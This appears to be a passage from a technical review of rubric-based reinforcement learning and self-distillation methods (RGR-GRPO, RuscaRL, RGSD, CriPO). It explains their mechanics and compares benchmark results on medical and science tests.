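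Using the rubric score as a reward partly teaches the model to work without the criteria in its prompt, but a reward can only reinforce what the model already does. If none of its eight answers changes the limits, none earns credit for that step. Researchers have tried two solutions. One is to have the model write some of its training answers with the criteria in its prompt. The other, called self-distillation, uses a copy of the model that sees the criteria to guide a copy that doesn't.

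### Adding a revised answer to the group

Bi and colleagues call their training method RGR-GRPO. It changes how GRPO puts together its group of eight answers to each training question:

1. The model writes seven answers from the question alone, and a judge grades each one against the rubric.
2. If the best answer meets every criterion, the model writes an eighth in the same way. Otherwise, the model revises its best answer with the failed criteria in view, and the revision becomes the eighth answer.
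3. The judge grades the eighth answer, and GRPO compares all eight rewards and adjusts the weights.

Suppose all seven answers to the calculus question leave the limits at 0 and 2 and score 0.30. Adding a revision that scores 1.00 raises the group's mean to 0.3875, so the revision is 0.6125 above the mean and each of the other answers is 0.0875 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the revision when given only the question, without the draft or the criteria.

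The revision contains tokens that the model would rarely have written without help. It wrote 4 as the upper limit because a criterion told it to, but from the question alone it might give that token a probability of only 0.01. Bi and colleagues want training to concentrate on such tokens. They therefore multiply the revision's advantage, its distance from the group's mean, by a different factor for each token:

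f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

Here p is the token's current probability given the question and the text so far. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases f by 0.076, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases f by only 0.001. So if the revision scored above the mean, training gains most by making the revision's unlikely tokens more likely.

The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks count correct final answers.

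| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.6 |
| Outcome reward | 52.3 |
| Rubric reward, factual criteria only | 53.5 |
| Rubric reward, all criteria | 53.7 |
| RGR-GRPO without the check in step 2 | 53.8 |
| RGR-GRPO without the reweighting | 54.5 |
| RGR-GRPO, factual criteria only | 55.2 |
| RGR-GRPO in full | 55.8 |

The prompts in these tests contain no rubric, so the model can't copy answers from one. Rubric rewards raise the score 1.4 points above the result with outcome rewards, and the revisions add another 2.1. A model with 3 billion parameters shows the same pattern, averaging 42.9 with outcome rewards, 43.6 with rubric rewards and 45.5 when the revisions are added. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its training run, which makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

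Process criteria contribute little, raising the average by 0.2 points when the rubric serves only as a reward and by 0.6 points in the full method. Most of the benefit comes from the factual criteria, which normally state the final answer. When a draft ends in the wrong value, these criteria give the model the right one, and it must write a solution that reaches it. It might find the correct method this way, or it might add the right value to a faulty argument, which would still earn the full reward. The better results on new questions suggest that many of the revisions were useful for training, but Bi and colleagues don't report how many were sound.

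The method also depends on revising only when necessary, and without the check in step 2 it does hardly better than rubric rewards alone. Bi and colleagues argue that text written with help makes training less stable, so it should enter the group only when the model can't manage without it. They also ran two other methods that mix in outside help, one that adds solutions written by o3 and one that has the model revise its answers using critiques based on the correct answer. Training broke down in both runs after about 100 steps, with sudden jumps in answer length and randomness, and their best checkpoints averaged 50.5 and 50.6.

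The check makes the model revise even a correct solution that never introduces u, because that solution fails some process criteria. The revision can't raise the reward, since the original already gets the full amount.

As training proceeds, the model's unaided answers more often meet the whole rubric, so it needs revisions less often. This is compatible with the stable gain from criteria in the checkpoint experiment, because that experiment used new questions, while RGR-GRPO goes through the same 10,000 or so training questions about four times. The model may therefore partly remember their solutions.

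### Withdrawing the criteria on a schedule

Zhou and colleagues give the model criteria before it writes, and then take them away. In their method, RuscaRL, the eight answers in a group see different shares of the rubric. With four criteria, the first answer would see all four at the start of training, the next ones 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the last none. A schedule then reduces all these amounts:

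share = 1 / (1 + e^(125(t − 0.2)))

Here t is the fraction of training completed. The share drops quickly, from 92 percent at t = 0.18 to 50 percent at t = 0.20 and 8 percent at t = 0.22, so the model spends more than three-quarters of its training without the help.

These results are for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first two tests use open-ended medical questions, and MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

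| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric reward, no criteria in the prompt | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Rubric reward, all criteria in the prompt throughout | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

Leaving the criteria in the prompt throughout training was worse than never showing them. Zhou and colleagues think the model then relies on the guidance instead of learning to answer without it. RuscaRL beats the plain rubric reward by 4.4 points on HealthBench and 8.8 on LLMEval-Med, but by only 1.2 on MedQA. RuscaRL seems to improve what the model includes in a long answer more than its ability to find the correct answer.

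Bi and colleagues object that a fixed schedule for removing the criteria ignores how much the model has learned. RGR-GRPO instead checks whether the model needs help on each question. In some of Hou and colleagues' runs, the reward collapsed when the criteria were removed, which supports this objection. Zhou and colleagues also had to adjust the timing for different models, placing the schedule's midpoint between 10 and 30 percent of the way through training.

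### The mismatch between training and use

RGR-GRPO and RuscaRL both train the model on answers that it wrote with help it won't have later. In a revised solution to the calculus question, every line after the substitution follows from the correct limits. Without the rubric, the model may wrongly write the limits as 0 and 2 and then have to continue from its own mistake, which never happens in the revised solution. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such early errors can spread through the rest of an answer.

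The mismatch also complicates the training calculation. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. If the model wrote the answer with criteria in view, researchers have to decide whether to include them when they calculate these probabilities. Zhou and colleagues tried three versions:

| New probability | Old probability | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
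|---|---|---|---|
| Without criteria | Without criteria | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Without criteria | With criteria | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| With criteria | With criteria | 45.7 | 55.7 |

The second version is mathematically correct for a model that will have to answer without criteria. But if a token has a probability of 0.9 with the criteria and 0.01 without them, the ratio is about 0.01, so the token has almost no effect on training even though the criteria made it likely. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor result to the large variation in these ratios. The third version trains the model to answer well with criteria, but the aim is for it to answer well without them.

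Both alternatives score lower than training with no criteria in the prompt. RuscaRL therefore works only if the calculation treats the aided answers as if the model had written them without help. The mismatch remains, but the benefit of better training answers apparently outweighs it.

Training a model simply to imitate answers written with a rubric can make it perform worse. Xia and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write answers with the full rubric in view, then trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to reproduce them. The small model's average on five medical and science tests fell from 64.2 to 58.8. The mismatch between writing with a rubric and answering without one may not be the only cause, since the small model was also learning another model's writing style.

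Answers written with help can also mention that help directly. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) trains models to develop research ideas from existing papers. The model writes training examples with information about the reference answer in its prompt. Without safeguards, the model copied and cited this information so freely that the examples were useless for training. One safeguard is to tell the model only how much weight each part of the rubric deserves, without revealing any content. Some safeguards removed all the leakage without lowering quality, but not in every case.

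### Learning from a copy that sees the rubric

Self-distillation avoids part of the mismatch by training the model on text that it wrote without help. Rezaei and colleagues' version, rubric-guided self-distillation (RGSD), starts with two identical copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, sees the rubric and stays fixed, while the other, the student, sees only the question and learns from the teacher.

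1. The student writes one answer.
2. The teacher reads the question, the rubric and the student's answer. At each point in the answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The teacher doesn't write an answer or give a grade. It shows how the same model would have continued the student's text if it had known the criteria. The quantity that training reduces is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities over the T tokens of the answer:

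L = (1/T) Σ D(Pₜ, Qₜ)

Pₜ is the student's set of probabilities for the token at position t, given the question and the answer so far. Qₜ is the teacher's, given the rubric as well. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M)

These sums run over the possible next tokens. D is zero if the student and the teacher give every token the same probability, and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the student has written 0 as the new lower limit and is about to write the upper one. It gives 2 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so D is about 0.21. Training reduces D by making the student more likely to write 4. Rezaei and colleagues also limit how much large differences can contribute, so that a few tokens don't dominate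 the training.

For models that reason before answering, RGSD leaves the reasoning out of the loss and trains directly only on the final answer. The teacher's reasoning often mentions the rubric, and a student that imitated it would learn to refer to criteria that aren't in its prompt. Leaving the reasoning out raised scores by 2 to 4 points. But because RGSD doesn't train the reasoning directly, a higher score isn't good evidence that the reasoning improved.

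#### Results against GRPO

Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO on four Qwen models. In the GRPO runs, GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers. GPT-5.4 judged all the test answers, which the models wrote without rubrics. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained models, in points.

| Test | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions from the training collection | 7.1 | 8.8 |
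| HealthBench | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Average for medicine | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Science questions from the training collection | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ResearchQA | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Average for science | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The overall averages of RGSD and GRPO are close enough to call a tie, as Rezaei and colleagues do. RGSD did better on new medical questions from the training collection, but GRPO did better on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from a different source. GRPO can also improve with a better judge. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers during training, GRPO scored 39.2 on the science questions, compared with 35.9 for RGSD, and the two methods were almost equal on the medical questions.

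RGSD's main advantage is that it takes less compute. GRPO generated 16 answers to each question in each of five passes through the data, so it needed 80 judge calls per question. That comes to about 1.0 million calls for the 12,519 medical questions and 1.6 million for the 19,806 science questions. RGSD generates one answer per question in each pass and needs no judge, although the teacher must process every answer.

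RGSD also led to fewer false statements than GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list and check the medical claims in HealthBench answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, an answer contained about 16 claims, 31 percent of them false. This rose to 26 claims with 35 percent false after RGSD, and to 38 claims with 45 percent false after GRPO. GPT-5.4 relied on its own knowledge for these checks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both methods seem to have made the answers less reliable.

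#### How much of the gain remains without the rubric

Rezaei and colleagues estimate that RGSD recovers about 20 percent of the gain from having the rubric in the prompt on medical questions, and about 11 percent on science questions. They divided the trained models' improvement (8.8 points on medical questions and 3.5 on science) by the average prompt-time gains reported earlier (about 45 and 33 points).

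The shares are rough because the trained models answered different questions from the prompted ones and had a stricter judge. Without a rubric, the untrained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33.0 on medical questions in the prompted models' evaluation but 25.1 in the trained models' evaluation, so comparing a prompted model's score directly with a trained model's would be misleading. A better estimate would use the same questions and judge for the untrained model, the trained model, and the untrained model with the rubric.

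Even so, most of the gain disappears when the rubric is removed. The task is easier in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, because each policy covers a whole category of requests instead of a single question.

### What the teacher should see

Rezaei and colleagues tested giving the teacher a complete answer instead of a rubric. The same model had written these answers with access to the rubric. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 34.0 on medical questions, compared with 36.8 when its teacher read the rubric itself. The researchers suggest that any one answer leaves out some of the criteria and commits the teacher to one way of explaining things.

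*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) attributes the difference to how tightly the extra information restricts the teacher. If the teacher is given the answer 42, almost any response that doesn't lead to 42 becomes implausible, whereas a rubric usually allows many good responses. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, draws on robotics research for the rule that extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see at test time, and risky if the student would have to memorize it.

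Both papers treat rubrics as the less restrictive kind of information, but a criterion that states the final answer restricts the teacher as much as an answer key would. Redacting final answers from the rubric should therefore make it safer for teaching as well as for prompting.

In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubric-based self-distillation partly on questions with one correct answer. They first trained a student model to write rubrics from the question alone, using a teacher that was given a reference answer. They then used these rubrics to teach a second student to answer questions, in much the same way as RGSD.

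The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The first three tests count correct answers. The overall average also includes three tests on which a judge grades open-ended answers.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | SciBench | PIQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 69.1 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, one overall score from a judge | 63.5 | 69.7 | 90.3 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, rubric reward | 62.1 | 70.2 | 90.3 | 69.6 |
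| Self-distillation, teacher sees a reference answer | 63.6 | 68.7 | 90.1 | 69.7 |
| Self-distillation, teacher sees a rubric | 64.5 | 70.8 | 90.8 | 70.6 |

Self-distillation with a rubric did best on every test in the table. Compared with no training, it raised accuracy by 3.9, 1.7 and 0.6 points on the tests that count correct answers, and raised a judge's scores by 4.9 to 8.9 points on the open-ended ones.

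Gu and colleagues also tested whether the teacher needs a good rubric. These are the averages with different ones:

| What the teacher saw | Average |
|---|---|
| The same general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Half of the question's rubric mixed with half of another question's | 69.9 |
| Another question's rubric | 70.0 |
| Half of the question's rubric | 70.2 |
| The question's full rubric | 70.6 |

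Training with another question's rubric still produced 4.1 points of the 4.7-point improvement, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on guidance about the question. The teacher's prompt may simply encourage more careful or complete answers, which the student then learns to give.

Gu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the teacher probably used the reference answer to make up for errors in the rubric. But their definition of the method gives the teacher only the question and the rubric at this stage. If it did have the reference answer, we could conclude little about rubrics from the results. A useful control would be a teacher given general advice but no rubric or reference answer.

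### Correcting one criterion at a time

Xia and colleagues' method, CriPO, combines self-distillation with GRPO. The model writes all eight answers without help, which avoids the mismatch, and GRPO uses their rubric scores as rewards. Self-distillation then deals with two kinds of criteria that GRPO handles badly.

The first kind are criteria that none of the eight answers meets, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. In CriPO, the teacher is the same model with a different prompt, which contains the best of the eight answers, up to three of these criteria, and an instruction to revise the answer. Although it is told to revise, the teacher only supplies probabilities for the tokens in the existing text, as in RGSD. Training uses the tokens where the teacher and the student differ most, since most of an answer doesn't have to change.

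The second kind consists of criteria that the model meets only in otherwise poor answers. In an example from the paper, four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points out of 8, and only the two 4-point answers meet a certain criterion. Both are below the mean of 4.25, so GRPO makes everything in them less likely, including the part that met the criterion. When Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions, more than a quarter of the questions had at least one such criterion.

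To protect the useful part of an answer, CriPO asks the teacher to remove whatever meets the criterion. Tokens that the teacher then considers unlikely probably belong to the useful part. CriPO stops GRPO from penalizing up to ten of these tokens, or gives them a small reward if no above-average answer meets the criterion. The selection is imprecise, since 44 percent of the tokens it picked were punctuation or formatting.

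The table gives average rubric scores on five medical and science tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. HeRL is another method that has the model revise answers using the criteria they failed.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Self-distillation alone, full rubric | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| HeRL | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| RuscaRL | 62.6 | 71.2 |
| CriPO | 64.1 | 72.4 |

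CriPO scores about 3 points higher than GRPO and about 1 point higher than the best method that trains on aided answers. Part of that 1-point lead may come from protecting the second kind of criteria rather than from avoiding the mismatch. RuscaRL and HeRL also beat GRPO, so training on aided answers can work well despite the mismatch. But their training runs took longer, averaging 27.5 hours for RuscaRL and 29.7 for HeRL, compared with 18.6 for CriPO and 17.4 for GRPO.

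Self-distillation alone made both models worse on average, which seems to conflict with the results from Rezaei and colleagues. With Qwen3-4B, it helped slightly on new questions from the training collections but lowered the HealthBench score by almost 10 points, whereas RGSD left a similar model's score there unchanged. Rezaei and colleagues' version instead keeps the teacher frozen, ignores the reasoning and measures the difference in probabilities another way. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters, so it's too early to say that self-distillation can replace a judge.

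CriPO also produces longer answers than GRPO. Xia and colleagues interpret the extra length as richer content because the rubric scores rise with it, but they don't report whether the longer answers contain more false claims.
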